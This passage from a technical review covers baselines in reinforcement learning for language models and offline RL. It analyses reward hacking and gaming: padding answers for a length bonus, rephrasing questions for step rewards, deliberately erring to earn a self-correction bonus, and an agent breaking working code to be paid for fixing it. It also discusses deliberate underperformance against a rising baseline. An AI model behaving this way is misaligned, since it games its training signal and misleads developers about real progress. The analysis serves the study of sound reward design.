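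The other results are harder to rely on. On a second safety dataset, the margin was only 36.7 to 30.6 percent. For helpfulness, the paper gives 58.0 to 35.0 percent in one table and 48.0 to 29.5 in another for what seems to be the same comparison. Its percentages for summarisation add up to 103. The size of the benefit also depended on which of two outside reward models was used to score the answers. On the second safety dataset, the contrastive method's answers scored higher 51.8 percent of the time with one and 76.3 percent with the other.

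A further test used Mistral 7B, another open model, and prompts designed to extract dangerous answers. These attacks succeeded 4.3 percent of the time after contrastive training and 11.6 percent after ordinary PPO. The method probably helped, at least with safety, but the experiments don't establish by how much.

### Why subtracting a constant could help

The improvement needs explaining because the subtracted average depends only on the prompt and, by the baseline proof, subtracting such a number doesn't change the average update.

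The subtraction may help because it reduces noise. PPO already subtracts its critic's prediction of the reward, and a perfect critic would make the contrastive term redundant. But a real critic has to learn the arbitrary offset in the reward model's scores for each prompt, and until it does, that offset adds noise to the advantage. Subtracting the starting model's average score removes most of this noise from the first update onward. This fits one helpfulness result, in which the lead over PPO grew from 2.9 points with one reference answer per prompt to 18.5 with five. On harmlessness, however, one reference answer worked nearly as well as five.

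If this explanation is right, the method should have no effect on GRPO, which has no critic. Subtracting the same number from all eight scores in a group also lowers their average by that number, so every advantage stays the same.

The other explanation is that Shen and colleagues changed more than the baseline. They stopped dividing rewards by a running standard deviation, a common step that they found slowed learning. They also multiplied the contrastive reward by the ratio of the average ordinary reward to the average contrastive reward. If ordinary scores average 6 and the learner outscores the starting model by 0.5 on average, the multiplier is 12. A one-point difference between two answers then counts for 12 points, while the penalty for drifting from the starting model stays the same, so the learner can drift much further in pursuit of reward. The multiplier is also erratic early in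 training, when the learner's average lead is close to zero. The experiments cannot distinguish this explanation from the one about noise.

A reward's level does matter if the policy can influence how often it collects the reward. *Beyond Imitation* (2025) rewards each token with the log probability that a fine-tuned model assigns to it. Log probabilities are never positive, so extra tokens can only lower the total, and the policy can gain by stopping early. Subtracting an earlier checkpoint's log probability for the same token removed a problem with how answers ended and made learning more stable.

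### Limiting the reward for a large lead

Other methods apply a curve to the difference, and the reference then affects what the model learns as well as the noise. Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, use

reward = log σ(score − reference score)

Here σ(d) = 1 / (1 + e^(−d)), the function in the Bradley–Terry formula. The reward rises almost linearly while an answer is well below the reference, then flattens out above it.

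Suppose one answer would beat the reference 99 percent of the time and another 99.9 percent. With raw scores and a drift penalty of strength 1, training multiplies the ratio of the second answer's probability to the first's by 10. With the curve, training multiplies it by only 1.01. The smaller factor seems sensible, since a reward model can hardly tell two such answers apart reliably.

In *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (2025), Fu, Zhao and colleagues dropped the logarithm and used σ(score − reference score), which stays between 0 and 1. They trained Gemma2-2B, a small open model, and had another language model compare its answers with the starting model's. With ordinary PPO, the answers became more than twice as long and won 0.1 percent of the comparisons after a correction for length. Their method won 70.8 percent, and the logarithmic version won 47.6 percent.

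The reference probably explains only part of the improvement. Rescaling the scores to a range set by the lowest and highest so far, without a reference, won 67.0 percent, so limiting extreme rewards may matter more. Subtracting the reference did help within curves of this kind, because it places the first answers near zero, where the curve is steepest. The benefit was smaller under GRPO, which supports the idea that much of it comes from a steadier critic. Fu and colleagues acknowledge that their method did little to improve the best version of the model reached during training. It mainly kept the model good for longer, giving developers more time to stop training.

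### What the theorem gets wrong

Shen and colleagues offer a theorem to explain why contrastive rewards cope with an unreliable judge. It assumes that the judge marks every answer 1 for right or 0 for wrong. Let c₀ be the chance that it marks a wrong answer right, c₁ the chance that it marks a right answer wrong, and p the chance that the learner's answer really is right. The theorem gives

average contrastive reward = (1 − c₀ − c₁) · P(the two scores differ) · (2p − 1)

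This formula cannot be correct, because the learner and the reference are the same model when training begins, so their average scores are equal and the average difference must be zero. Suppose the judge never errs and both give the right answer 80 percent of the time, independently. Their scores then differ 32 percent of the time, and the formula gives 0.32 × 0.6 = 0.19. If both are right 20 percent of the time, it gives −0.19.

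The mistake is in a step of the proof that assumes the two scores are equally likely to agree whether the learner is right or wrong. In the example, they agree 80 percent of the time when the learner is right and 20 percent when it is wrong.

The correct result is simpler. A model that is right with probability p gets an average score of c₀ + (1 − c₀ − c₁)p. If q is the reference's chance of being right, and the judge makes errors at the same rates on both models' answers, then

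average contrastive reward = (1 − c₀ − c₁) · (p − q)

The reward is therefore the learner's true improvement multiplied by a factor that shrinks as the judge becomes less reliable. The factor is 0.8 if the judge is right 90 percent of the time on both correct and incorrect answers, and 0 if it guesses at random.

The average gap between a right answer's score and a wrong answer's score is 1 − c₀ − c₁ whether or not anything is subtracted, so ordinary rewards also give less weight to prompts that the judge scores unreliably. Shen and colleagues present this factor as a benefit of their method. Their claim that the method also gives less weight to difficult prompts depends on the factor 2p − 1, which the correct formula does not contain.

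### Which of the judge's errors cancel

Real judges also make errors that depend on the answer. Suppose a judge adds 3 points to every answer on one prompt and also adds a point for every 100 words.

| Answer | True quality | Leniency | Length bonus | Score | Score minus reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference, 200 words | 5 | 3 | 2 | 10 | 0 |
| Learner, 200 words | 6 | 3 | 2 | 11 | +1 |
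| Learner, 500 words | 5 | 3 | 5 | 13 | +3 |

Subtracting the starting model's score removes the judge's leniency completely. It also removes the reference's own length bonus, but the learner still gains a point for every 100 words it adds. As a result, the padded answer gets three times the reward of the better answer, even though it is no better than the reference.

Such biases are a normal product of training on preferences. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026) shows that Bradley–Terry scores can exactly represent a consistent preference for a familiar format or a concise answer. This preference reverses the order of two answers whenever it outweighs their difference in quality. The training data may even support the bias, since its longer answers can be better on average. *Patterning in Practice* (2026) therefore changes the judge by estimating how each training pair affects the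 reward model's errors on a separate test, reweighting the pairs, and retraining the reward model.

Retraining a judge on its own verdicts is riskier. In *The Flip Side of RLHF*, Wang and colleagues split a learner's answers into those above and below its expected score, then train the reward model to widen the gap between the two groups. If long answers land in the upper group because the reward model gives a bonus for length, this training could increase the bonus. The method raised average accuracy on six tests of reward models from 76.0 to 77.3 percent, but it has no outside standard for detecting this kind of error.

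When the learner and the reference model make the same mistake, a judge that cannot detect it is worse than a biased one. If the judge cannot tell a right dose from a wrong one, the difference between the two models' scores stays at zero even after the learner finds the right dose. Switching to a pass mark does not help, because it relies on the same judge's score. The developer needs a different judge, or a source such as the dosing label.

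### How independent the mistakes are

The theorem also assumes that the learner's score and the reference's score are independent once the truth is known. This assumption is least plausible when the reference is the learner's own starting model. For example, the models tested on questions about painkillers usually repeated their most frequent answer, and that answer was often wrong.

Using another developer's model as the reference would help somewhat. Kim and colleagues also examined 349 models on a second set of 12,032 questions, most with ten options. When two models both erred, they chose the same wrong answer 42 percent of the time, compared with 13 percent if they had picked at random. Sharing an architecture raised the rate by about 8 percentage points, and sharing a developer raised it by about 7.

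On their other set of questions, sharing a developer raised agreement on wrong answers by only 2 points, while two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average agreed about 13 points more often. In one extreme case, models from Google and the company Writer were both wrong on about 22 percent of the questions and gave the same wrong answer almost every time, although no public information connects them. Accurate models, the obvious choice of reference, are therefore also the most likely to share an accurate learner's remaining mistakes. The Colombian law study also found high agreement, which suggests that the problem persists in newer models.

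The judge may share these mistakes. Kim and colleagues used one model's answers to mark the other models. The judge overstated the accuracy of models weaker than itself because it accepted wrong answers that matched its own, and the effect was stronger for models from the same company. It understated the accuracy of better models. A learner that corrects a mistake the judge still makes would therefore lose marks for the correction.

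This is a particular concern for contrastive rewards, because Shen and colleagues built the learner, the reference and the reward model from the same fine-tuned Llama model. Kim and colleagues recommend checking each pairing of model and judge against known correct answers. Training would require repeating that check as the learner changes, because the judge may make errors at different rates on the learner's new answers and on the stored ones.

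### How strong the reference should be

With plain subtraction, using a stronger or weaker reference model doesn't change the average update. If the reward is nonlinear in the score difference, or if the reference helps score individual steps, the choice of reference can matter as much as the choice of peer firms does for executive pay.

With the logarithmic curve, an extra point counts 20 times as much three points below the reference as it does three points above. If the reference is too weak, nearly every answer lies on the flat part of the curve, where improving adds little reward. If it is too strong, the curve is almost straight over the range the model can reach, so it no longer limits the effect of extreme scores. Wang, Nagpal and colleagues recommend using a good answer that the model can achieve as the reference. For helpfulness, they had the starting model answer each prompt 64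 times and used the 85th-percentile score. For harmlessness, they used stock refusals such as "I can't answer that".

*Rewarding Progress* (Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues, 2024) reports a similar trade-off in scoring the steps of mathematical solutions. A reference model tries to finish the problem before and after each of the learner's steps, and the change in its chance of success becomes an extra reward for that step. This reward depends on what the learner wrote, so it can change what the learner learns.

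Using the learner as the reference adds nothing to the usual update. A very weak reference fails after any step and a very strong one succeeds after any step, so their results don't distinguish good steps from bad ones. A stronger reference than the learner can be the same model given several attempts, at least one of which has to succeed.

| Attempts | Success after the good step | Success after the poor step | Difference |
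|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 10% | 20 points |
| 2 | 51% | 19% | 32 points |
| 4 | 76% | 34% | 42 points |
| 32 | over 99.9% | 97% | 3 points |

In their experiments with a two-billion-parameter model, a reference with four attempts also guided the search for solutions better than one with two or 32. The best reference can even be weaker than the learner. A nine-billion-parameter model was a more useful reference for a 27-billion-parameter learner than the 27-billion-parameter model itself.

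In reinforcement learning, adding these step rewards improved accuracy by more than 7 percent over rewarding final answers alone, and training reached that accuracy about six times faster. When Setlur and colleagues rewarded a strong reference model's chance of success after each step, without subtracting its chance before the step, the learner only rephrased the question. A strong model can solve the rephrased question just as well, so rephrasing earned a high reward without making any progress.

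A large difference between steps is useful only if it favors the better step, so Setlur and colleagues' theory also requires that the reference not rank steps too differently from the learner's own chances of success. They could check final answers with a program, so the reference succeeded only when its answer was correct. If a fallible reward model replaced the program, the reference might seem to succeed by exploiting the same length bonus or blind spot as the learner, and the step rewards would then spread that error through the whole solution.

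## Baselines that move with the learner or can be lowered by it

The starting model's stored scores stay the same as the learner changes. Other methods compare the learner with something that changes during training, such as a recent copy of itself or its own first attempt at a problem. Such a baseline keeps up with the learner, but the learner may also be able to influence it. If so, the learner could get more reward by making the baseline worse instead of doing better.

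### Rewarding a thought for what it adds

Language models first learn by predicting the next token (a word or part of a word) in ordinary text. Developers usually add reinforcement learning later, but *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) describes several methods that bring it into this first stage. Hatamizadeh, Akter and colleagues at the chip company NVIDIA introduced one of these methods, reinforcement learning pretraining, in *RLP* (2025).

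At a randomly chosen point in a document, the model writes a chain of thought, which is a passage of reasoning, before it predicts the next token. The reward for a thought c is

r(c) = log p(x | context, c) − log p̄(x | context)

Here x is the actual next token, and p is the probability the model gives it after the thought. The baseline uses p̄, the probability a copy of the model gives x without thinking first. If the copy gives the token 20 percent and the thought raises this to 40 percent, the reward is log 2, or about 0.69. If the thought lowers it to 10 percent, the reward is about −0.69. The method needs no grader, because the document supplies the right token.

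The copy follows the learner slowly. After each update, its parameters become

copy = 0.999 × copy + 0.001 × current model

After 1,000 updates, the starting model still makes up 37 percent of this average.

Hatamizadeh and colleagues argue that a frozen copy would fall too far behind. If the learner improves until it gives the token a 40 percent probability without thinking, a useless thought that leaves the probability unchanged would still earn 0.69 against the frozen copy. They also reject a copy that is always up to date, because they expect the difference to shrink towards zero and lead to degenerate strategies. This argument seems weaker. Comparing the learner with an up-to-date copy that doesn't think would measure exactly what the thought adds, so the difference would be near zero only if thinking didn't help.

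### How much RLP improved the model

The table shows the average accuracy, in percent, of Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model, on mathematics and science tests. Post-training consisted of fine-tuning on reasoning examples, then reinforcement learning on mathematics problems with checkable answers.

| Model | Before post-training | After identical post-training |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 30.3 | 39.3 |
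| After ordinary further pretraining | 30.9 | 39.9 |
| After RLP | 36.0 | 42.5 |

RLP's lead over ordinary pretraining halved after post-training, from 5.2 percentage points to 2.6. With a 12-billion-parameter model, the lead over the version without RLP fell from 18.5 points to 2.8. Hatamizadeh and colleagues say that RLP's gains compound with post-training, but post-training apparently supplies much of the same improvement, although some of RLP's advantage remains.

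Part of the early lead also exists because the ordinary pretraining lowered accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, from 50 to 42 percent. RLP raised it to 56 percent.

Both methods used the same text, but RLP needs more computation because it writes 16 thoughts at each chosen point. In a separate comparison, ordinary pretraining used about 35 times as much text to equalise the computation. RLP still led, 43.4 percent to 38.0 percent, so extra computation probably doesn't explain the gain.

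### The copy's score cancels

The slowly moving copy probably doesn't explain it either. RLP compares the G thoughts written at the same point and gives each the advantage

A = G/(G − 1) · (r − r̄)

where r̄ is their average reward. The copy's score depends on the preceding text and the next token but not on the thought, so it cancels here just as the starting model's score does under GRPO. The table shows this for four thoughts and two possible copies.

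| Probability after the thought | Reward if the copy gives 20% | Reward if the copy gives 50% | Advantage in both cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | +0.69 | −0.22 | +0.79 |
| 30% | +0.41 | −0.51 | +0.41 |
| 20% | 0 | −0.92 | −0.14 |
| 10% | −0.69 | −1.61 | −1.06 |

All four thoughts make the prediction worse than the stronger copy's, yet training still reinforces the best two. Hatamizadeh and colleagues defend this by arguing that moving probability towards less harmful thoughts raises the average reward. In their example, one update does raise it, from −0.550 to −0.528. But the best thought becomes helpful two rounds later only because they assume that its reward improves.

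The model also can't learn from the group when to skip thinking, because every attempt in it contains a thought. Adding an attempt without a thought to each group would provide the missing comparison.

No other step in the published algorithm reintroduces the copy's score. The algorithm doesn't divide by the spread of rewards, and it clips updates using advantages that no longer contain the copy's score. It chooses positions at random, not by reward, and passes no gradient through the copy. Even without the group average, the copy's score would affect only the noise in the updates, by the baseline proof.

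Hatamizadeh and colleagues tested how fast the copy should move. They tried weights of 0.99, 0.995, 0.999 and 0.9995 on the old copy. Average accuracy ranged from 38.8 to 39.5 percent and was highest at 0.999, which they take as support for their choice. But if the code follows the published algorithm, the copy's speed cannot affect training, and the 0.7-point difference must come from chance. In a run of 200 updates, the length they used for several other comparisons, the starting model would make up 13 percent of the copy at a weight of 0.99 and 82 percent at 0.999, so a fairly current copy and a nearly frozen one gave almost the same result. The length of the thoughts mattered far more. In another test, cutting the limit from 2,048 tokens to 64 lowered average accuracy from 42.2 to 11.5 percent.

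A similar reward works without a copy of the model. In *Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning*, Kwiatkowski, Butt and colleagues (2026) rewarded each thought with the log probability of the reference answer that followed it, then subtracted the average reward of the other thoughts for the same prompt. RLP's advantage has exactly this form because of its factor G/(G − 1).

Of the rewards they compared, only this one performed well both on mathematics problems with checkable answers and on long answers that no program could check. On the long answers, though, it only matched ordinary fine-tuning, and the thoughts became very short and stayed that way. Their method also trains the model on the reference answer itself, which RLP doesn't, so it is not a direct test of RLP without the copy.

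### Could the learner weaken its own copy?

Hatamizadeh and colleagues considered whether the learner in RLP could raise its reward by worsening the copy of itself that serves as the baseline. They answer that the copy can get worse only if the learner does so first, and that the reward would penalise this. But a learner could get worse at predicting without first generating a thought while remaining just as good with one, and its reward would then rise as the copy got worse in the same way.

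The cancellation gives better protection because a thought's advantage doesn't include the copy's score, so training doesn't reward any thought for lowering it. Prediction without thoughts could still get worse as a side effect, because the model uses the same parameters with and without thoughts. The average reward would then rise even though the model had not improved, which makes it an unreliable measure of progress. Hatamizadeh and colleagues report that the trained model predicts ordinary text better than before. But they attribute this to its thoughts, so the result may not show how well it predicts without them.

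### A bonus for improving on a first attempt

The risk is more direct when the baseline is an answer the learner has just written. Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues (2024), in *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning*, trained Google's Gemini models to answer a problem twice. Between the attempts, an instruction says that the first answer might contain an error, without revealing whether it does. When training rewarded only correctness, the models learned to give their best answer first and then seldom changed it. To encourage correction, the method, called SCoRe, adds a bonus to the second attempt's reward:

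bonus = α · (r₂ − r₁)

The rewards r₁ and r₂ are 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and α is 10. The table shows the total reward for both attempts.

| First attempt | Second attempt | Total without bonus | Total with bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 2 | 2 |
| Wrong | Right | 1 | 11 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 0 | 0 |
| Right | Wrong | 1 | −9 |

If training rewarded the first attempt with this total, the model could score highest by making a mistake and then correcting it. After training on mathematics, the model kept 98 percent of its right first answers but corrected only 14.5 percent of its wrong ones. At those rates, the total would average 1.7 after a right first answer and 1.6 after a wrong one, so ordinary mistakes wouldn't raise the reward. But a mistake the model could reliably undo, such as a deliberately misplaced decimal point, would give a total of 11.

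SCoRe prevents this by crediting each attempt only with its own immediate reward. The first attempt receives r₁, so a right first answer is always worth more than a wrong one, and only the second attempt receives the bonus. An earlier stage of training improves second attempts while penalising first attempts for drifting from the original model's. Kumar and colleagues added this stage to keep the two attempts from becoming too alike, but it also makes it harder for the model to lower its own baseline.

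Separating the credit has another consequence. By the time the model writes its second attempt, the first is already fixed. The second attempt's reward is

r₂ + 10 · (r₂ − r₁) = 11r₂ − 10r₁

The first attempt's score is the same whatever the model writes next, so subtracting it changes the noise in the updates but not their average. In effect, the bonus makes correctness on the second attempt count 11 times as much.

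The bonus does not appear to have made first attempts worse. On 500 mathematics problems, training with the bonus raised first-attempt accuracy from 52.6 to 60.0 percent and second-attempt accuracy from 41.4 to 64.4 percent. Training without it gave the same first-attempt accuracy and a second-attempt accuracy of 62.6 percent, a difference of about nine problems. On the programming benchmark HumanEval, first-attempt accuracy fell from 53.7 to 52.4 percent, a difference of only two problems.

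Kumar and colleagues also tried crediting the first attempt with 80 percent of the second attempt's reward, using an α of 1. The model went back to seldom correcting itself. This doesn't test whether a model would learn to fail first, because the first attempt's credit was then

r₁ + 0.8 · (2r₂ − r₁) = 0.2r₁ + 1.6r₂

A correct first answer still raises the model's credit. With an α of 10, the credit would have been −7r₁ + 8.8r₂, so a correct first answer would have lowered it sharply.

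The usual measure of self-correction, the gain between attempts, has the same weakness as the bonus. On HumanEval, the gain grew from 3.0 to 12.2 points, and 1.3 points of that increase came from a lower score on the first attempt. Second-attempt accuracy is a safer measure because the model can't raise it by doing worse on the first attempt.

### Defending a right answer

Training a model to improve on its first answer is only useful if the model also keeps that answer when it is correct. Abbasloo and Cheng (2026), in *Benchmarks Don't Talk Back*, retrained two newer models, Qwen3-8B and Gemma-2 9B, with SCoRe and had other models challenge their answers. The retrained models gave better first answers but abandoned correct ones about as often as before. SCoRe doesn't train models against an opponent, so this result is better evidence of limited transfer than of failure at its original task.

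In their alternative, the model answers, argues against its own answer, rules on whether the objection is correct, and answers again. Unlike SCoRe, this method credits the first answer with the result of the whole exchange, so the size of each reward matters. If the ruling is correct, the totals for reaching a right final answer are

- 2.4 if the first answer was right
- 2.4 if the first answer and the objection were both wrong
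- 1.4 if the first answer was wrong and the objection was right

The model earns a bonus for finding the right answer when neither side had it, but the bonus only brings its reward up to what it would have earned by being right from the start. Deliberately making a mistake and then correcting it therefore never earns more reward than answering correctly both times. The method also penalises abandoning a right answer and rejecting a correct objection equally, so always holding firm and always giving in both risk a penalty.

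Against 11 strong challengers, Qwen3-8B trained this way abandoned right answers an average of 25 percentage points less often than the comparison models. For Gemma-2 9B, the difference was 36 points. First answers didn't get worse, so the improvement didn't come from lowering the baseline.

### Targets that rise with past results

People can see how their current work will affect their future baseline. Weitzman (1980), in *The "Ratchet Principle" and Performance Incentives*, studied enterprises whose planners used current output to set future targets. These enterprises faced the ratchet effect, which can also make chicken growers hold back effort.

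Suppose a factory earns $1 for each unit above its target, and next year's target equals this year's output. One extra unit earns $1 now but costs $1 next year. If the manager values next year's dollar at 90 cents, the extra unit is worth only 10 cents. If the target moves halfway towards each year's output, the unit is still worth only 18 cents, because it raises the targets for several years. In the manager's final year, an extra unit is worth the full dollar.

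Macartney (2016), in *The Dynamic Effects of Educational Accountability*, studied accountability schemes that judge schools by how much pupils improve on earlier scores. A high score this year makes next year's improvement harder, but this matters to the school only if the pupil is still there. If one school ends at fifth grade and another at eighth, only the second has a reason to keep fifth graders' scores down. This difference between schools makes the incentive's effect easier to detect.

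Macartney used such differences in the grades that schools cover and found compelling evidence of ratchet effects. The distortion was smaller when schools had less time left with their pupils. This comparison is more convincing than a simple before-and-after study because it tests for the pattern that strategic behaviour should produce. Pay for percentile could create the same incentive in a school that keeps its pupils, because lower scores this year would place those pupils in weaker groups next year.

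The effect depends on whether workers have alternatives. *Competition and the Ratchet Effect* (Charness, Kuhn and Villeval, 2011) reports laboratory experiments in which workers held back substantially when there was no competition in the labour market. This behaviour nearly disappeared when competition was introduced, whether conditions favoured firms or workers. One likely reason is that a firm that punishes good results with tougher terms risks losing its best workers.

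Evidence about senior managers is harder to interpret. *The Ratchet Effect* (Matejka, Mahlendorf and Schäffer, 2020) shows that the tests in earlier studies can find a ratchet effect where there is none. Rising targets alone don't prove that anyone held back, since a company may raise a target because it has learned that the old one was too easy.

### Fruit pickers who slowed down

Workers can also lower a baseline together. In *Social Preferences and the Response to Incentives*, Bandiera, Barankay and Rasul (2005) used personnel records to compare fruit pickers' productivity under two pay schemes. One was a piece rate, which paid each worker for the amount picked. The other based pay on a worker's productivity relative to the group's average, as described in an earlier version of the study, *Relative and Absolute Incentives* (2004). The average worker was at least 50 percent more productive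 under the piece rate.

To see why relative pay could have this effect, suppose ten workers each pick 10 kilograms an hour, and each earns $10 times their own output divided by the group's average. If one worker speeds up to 15 kilograms, the average rises to 10.5 and that worker earns $14.29. The other nine drop to $9.52 each, so the whole gain comes out of their pay. If all ten speed up to 15 kilograms, everyone still earns $10 for more work, so the group is better off if everyone works slowly.

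The pickers gave some weight to this cost to others, especially when they worked beside friends. Under the piece rate, friendships didn't affect productivity. Other changes in working conditions might explain part of the 50 percent gap, but they wouldn't easily explain this contrast.

Bandiera and colleagues found that pickers held back only when they could watch one another. Purely altruistic pickers would have held back even when unseen, so kindness doesn't seem to be the whole explanation. The pickers may have feared retaliation or expected the favour in return. Chicken growers paid against a group average also reduce one another's pay by doing well, but they work on separate farms in groups that keep changing, which should make mutual restraint much harder to maintain.

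### Holding back without intending to

The factory manager holds back because a good result would bring a harder target, and the pickers hold back because they know their colleagues will notice. A model can learn to lower its baseline without reasoning like this if training credits it for the result.

Suppose a model gets an easy sum right on the first attempt 95 percent of the time, slips the other 5 percent, and always gets the second attempt right. Suppose also that a single parameter sets the log odds of a slip. If training credited the first attempt with the total from the SCoRe table, a slip would receive 11 and a right answer 2. One average update with a step size of 1 would raise the chance of a slip from 5 to 7.5 percent, and repeated updates would make a slip the usual first answer. Random slips are enough to start this process, without any planning by the model. With SCoRe's separate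 credit, the same update would lower the chance of a slip to 4.8 percent.

The fruit pickers' problem, by contrast, has no equivalent in ordinary GRPO. The advantages in a group always add up to zero, so eight better answers get no more in total than eight worse ones, and a team of people paid this way might agree to slow down. But GRPO's updates don't maximise the total. They treat the group's average as fixed and reinforce each answer for its own score, without accounting for how a higher score lowers the advantages of the other seven.

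The ratchet effect doesn't arise automatically either. If a model's latest scores raise its future baseline, they reduce its later rewards, but the basic update doesn't account for this because it uses only the current reward. A model that could reason about its own training might hold back deliberately, but none of these experiments tested for that.

Training can unintentionally teach a model to lower its own baseline when the same reward covers both setting the baseline and beating it. For example, a programming agent that earns a point for each failing test it fixes could learn to break working code first. Comparing the final number of failing tests only with the number before the agent started would remove this incentive.

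## Learning from old data without falling below the existing policy

A language model in training can try an answer and see how it scores, but a hospital can't let a program experiment on patients that way. To find a better treatment rule, the hospital has to use records of what its doctors did under the old one, a problem known as offline reinforcement learning. The records contain little about treatments the doctors seldom gave, so they fit several different accounts of how patients respond.

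In *MAHALO*, Li, Boots and Cheng (2023) give the example of a two-legged robot whose records show that falling earns no reward. Every hypothesis that fits these records gives falling a reward of zero, but the hypotheses may differ about other behaviour, and the learner doesn't know which one is true.

Optimism about untried actions is useful when a learner can experiment, because trying them soon shows whether the optimism was justified. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that optimism fails offline because the learner can't test its optimistic estimates before it has to act on them. Offline methods therefore tend to be pessimistic, either about how well a new policy will perform or about how much it will improve on the existing one.

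### Two cautious rules

Write J(π, M) for the average reward of policy π in world M. The two rules are

absolute pessimism: choose π to maximise the minimum over M of J(π, M)

relative pessimism: choose π to maximise the minimum over M of [J(π, M) − J(existing, M)]

Suppose the hospital has one alternative to its existing policy, and two worlds fit its records.

| Policy | World 1 | World 2 | Worst performance | Worst improvement |
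|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existing | 10 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Alternative | 5 | 3 | 3 | −5 |

Absolute pessimism picks the alternative, which earns at least 3 but 5 less than the existing policy if world 1 is real. Relative pessimism keeps the existing policy and gives up a gain of 1 if world 2 is real. Only relative pessimism ensures that the hospital does no worse than before. This kind of stability is separate from having less noisy updates.

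If the hospital knew which world was real, both rules would keep the existing policy in world 1 and switch in world 2, because subtracting the same number from both policies' rewards can't change their order. The subtraction matters when the hospital doesn't know, because it takes away 10 in one world and 2 in the other. *ARMOR* (Xie, Bhardwaj and colleagues, 2022) makes the general point that absolute and relative performance are equivalent goals with full information but can lead to different policies when data are missing.

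The rules would also agree if the existing policy earned the same in both worlds, however uncertain the alternative was. This is probably the usual case when the existing policy produced the records, unless the records are few. It is less likely when the hospital wants to improve on some other policy.

Relative pessimism favours the policy already in use, because it allows a change only if another policy does better in every remaining world. If the alternative had been in use first, switching to the current policy would gain 5 in world 1 but lose 1 in world 2, so the rule would have kept the alternative. Xie and colleagues prove that the rule can't improve on a policy that is the best choice for any one remaining world, even if that world is implausibly favourable.

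Xie and colleagues also discuss a third rule, which minimises the largest shortfall from the best policy for each world. In the example, this means using the alternative one sixth of the time, for an average shortfall of 0.83 in either world. They argue that none of the three rules is better in general because each defines a different goal. A hospital that must not harm patients by changing its practice has a clear reason to choose relative pessimism, but only if its present practice is acceptable.

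### Comparing both policies in the same world

An older way to protect the existing policy was to accept a new one only if its worst possible result beat the existing policy's best. *Safe Policy Improvement by Minimizing Robust Baseline Regret* (Petrik, Chow and Ghavamzadeh, 2016) gives an example in which this test rejects a better policy. An uncertain event adds either 10 or −10 to the reward of both policies, and the new policy earns 1 more from an earlier decision whose outcome is certain. The new policy therefore earns 11 or −9, and the existing one 10 or −10. The test compares −9 with 10 and rejects the new policy, although it is better by 1 whichever way the event turns out. Comparing the policies under the same outcome cancels the event's effect.

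The method chooses the policy with the largest worst-case improvement over the existing policy. The existing policy improves on itself by exactly 0 in every world, so the chosen policy's worst-case improvement can't be below 0. If the real world is one of those considered, the real improvement is at least as large as the worst-case one, so the chosen policy does no worse than the existing policy.

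Everything then depends on including the real world. *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (2025), a survey, notes that classical work on robust planning takes the set of worlds as given, whereas offline learning has to construct it from data. Petrik and colleagues include every world in which the probabilities of what happens after each action stay within a distance e of their estimates:

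e = √((2/N) · ln(S · A · 2^S / δ))

N is the number of records of that action in that state, S is the number of states, A is the number of actions, and δ is the chance that the set does not contain the real world. The distance is the sum of the absolute differences in the probabilities. With 10 states, 4 actions and 95 percent confidence, a distance of 0.1 requires about 2,700 records of every action in every state. A smaller set would permit more improvement, but with less confidence that it contains the real world.

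The best policy may have to choose actions at random. Suppose one action gains 1 over the existing policy in world 1 and nothing in world 2, while another gains nothing in world 1 and 1 in world 2. A policy that always takes the same action could gain nothing, but one that takes each action half the time gains 0.5 on average in either world.

Finding the best policy exactly is NP-hard, so no known method does it efficiently in general. Petrik and colleagues approximate it by assuming that the effects of the existing policy's own actions are known perfectly. The existing policy's reward is then the same in every world, so the two rules give the same policy and the problem becomes tractable. The assumption is reasonable when the existing policy produced plenty of data, but the safety proof no longer applies if the assumption is wrong.

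They tested the approximation on a simulated website, where the program had to guide customers, and on trading electricity with a battery. When there were few records of the website, simply trusting the estimated model could produce a policy much worse than the existing one. The approximation still improved on the existing policy by changing its actions only where the model was accurate. It also did best in most of the battery tests, though those results were averaged over only five runs.

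### Relative pessimism with neural networks

Cheng, Xie and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarially Trained Actor Critic for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, introduced the term "relative pessimism" and made the idea work with neural networks. One network, the actor, is the new policy. Another, the critic, estimates the total future reward f of taking an action in a given state. The actor tries to maximise

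L(π, f) = average over recorded states of [f(the new policy's action) − f(the recorded action)]

For each policy, the critic looks for the estimates that make the new policy look worst beside the old one, while still fitting the records. It minimises

L(π, f) + β · E(π, f)

where E measures how badly the estimates fit the recorded rewards and what followed them. A higher β forces the critic to fit the data more closely.

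The proof resembles the earlier one. The critic can choose the true estimates, for which E is zero and L equals the real improvement, up to a constant factor. Since the critic minimizes the total and E is never negative, its L can't exceed the real improvement. An actor that copies the existing policy gets an L of 0 from any critic, so the best policy has an L of at least 0 and its real improvement can't be negative. This holds for every β ≥ 0.

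Absolute pessimism lacks this protection because its critic minimises the new policy's predicted reward instead of its lead over the existing policy. If β is zero, the critic doesn't have to fit the data. It can give every policy the lowest possible value, which leaves the actor no basis for choosing among them. Under relative pessimism with β at zero, the actor's safest choice is to imitate the existing policy. Cheng and colleagues therefore suggest starting at zero and raising β until performance drops. On one simulated robot, relative pessimism beat the existing policy for values of β from 0.01 to 10, while absolute pessimism beat it only in a narrow range.

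The proof assumes that the critic network can represent the true values, that the actor network can represent the existing policy, and that training finds a good solution. With N records, the guarantee loosens by an error that shrinks roughly as 1/√N, plus a term proportional to β/N.

Cheng and colleagues tested both rules on 24 sets of records from simulated robots. The table shows scores for four of those sets, where about 100 is expert performance.

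| Task and source of records | Existing policy | Relative pessimism | Absolute pessimism |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopping, mixed medium and expert | 64.7 | 111.9 | 46.5 |
| Walking, medium | 62.0 | 89.6 | 89.6 |
| Opening a door, expert | 100.5 | 99.3 | 48.3 |
| Moving an object, human | 86.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

Across all 24, the final policy scored below the existing one 10 times under relative pessimism and 14 times under absolute pessimism. In two of relative pessimism's failures, the policy fell short by only about 1 and 2 points. The other eight, most of them severe, were on records from human demonstrators or from programs trained to imitate them.

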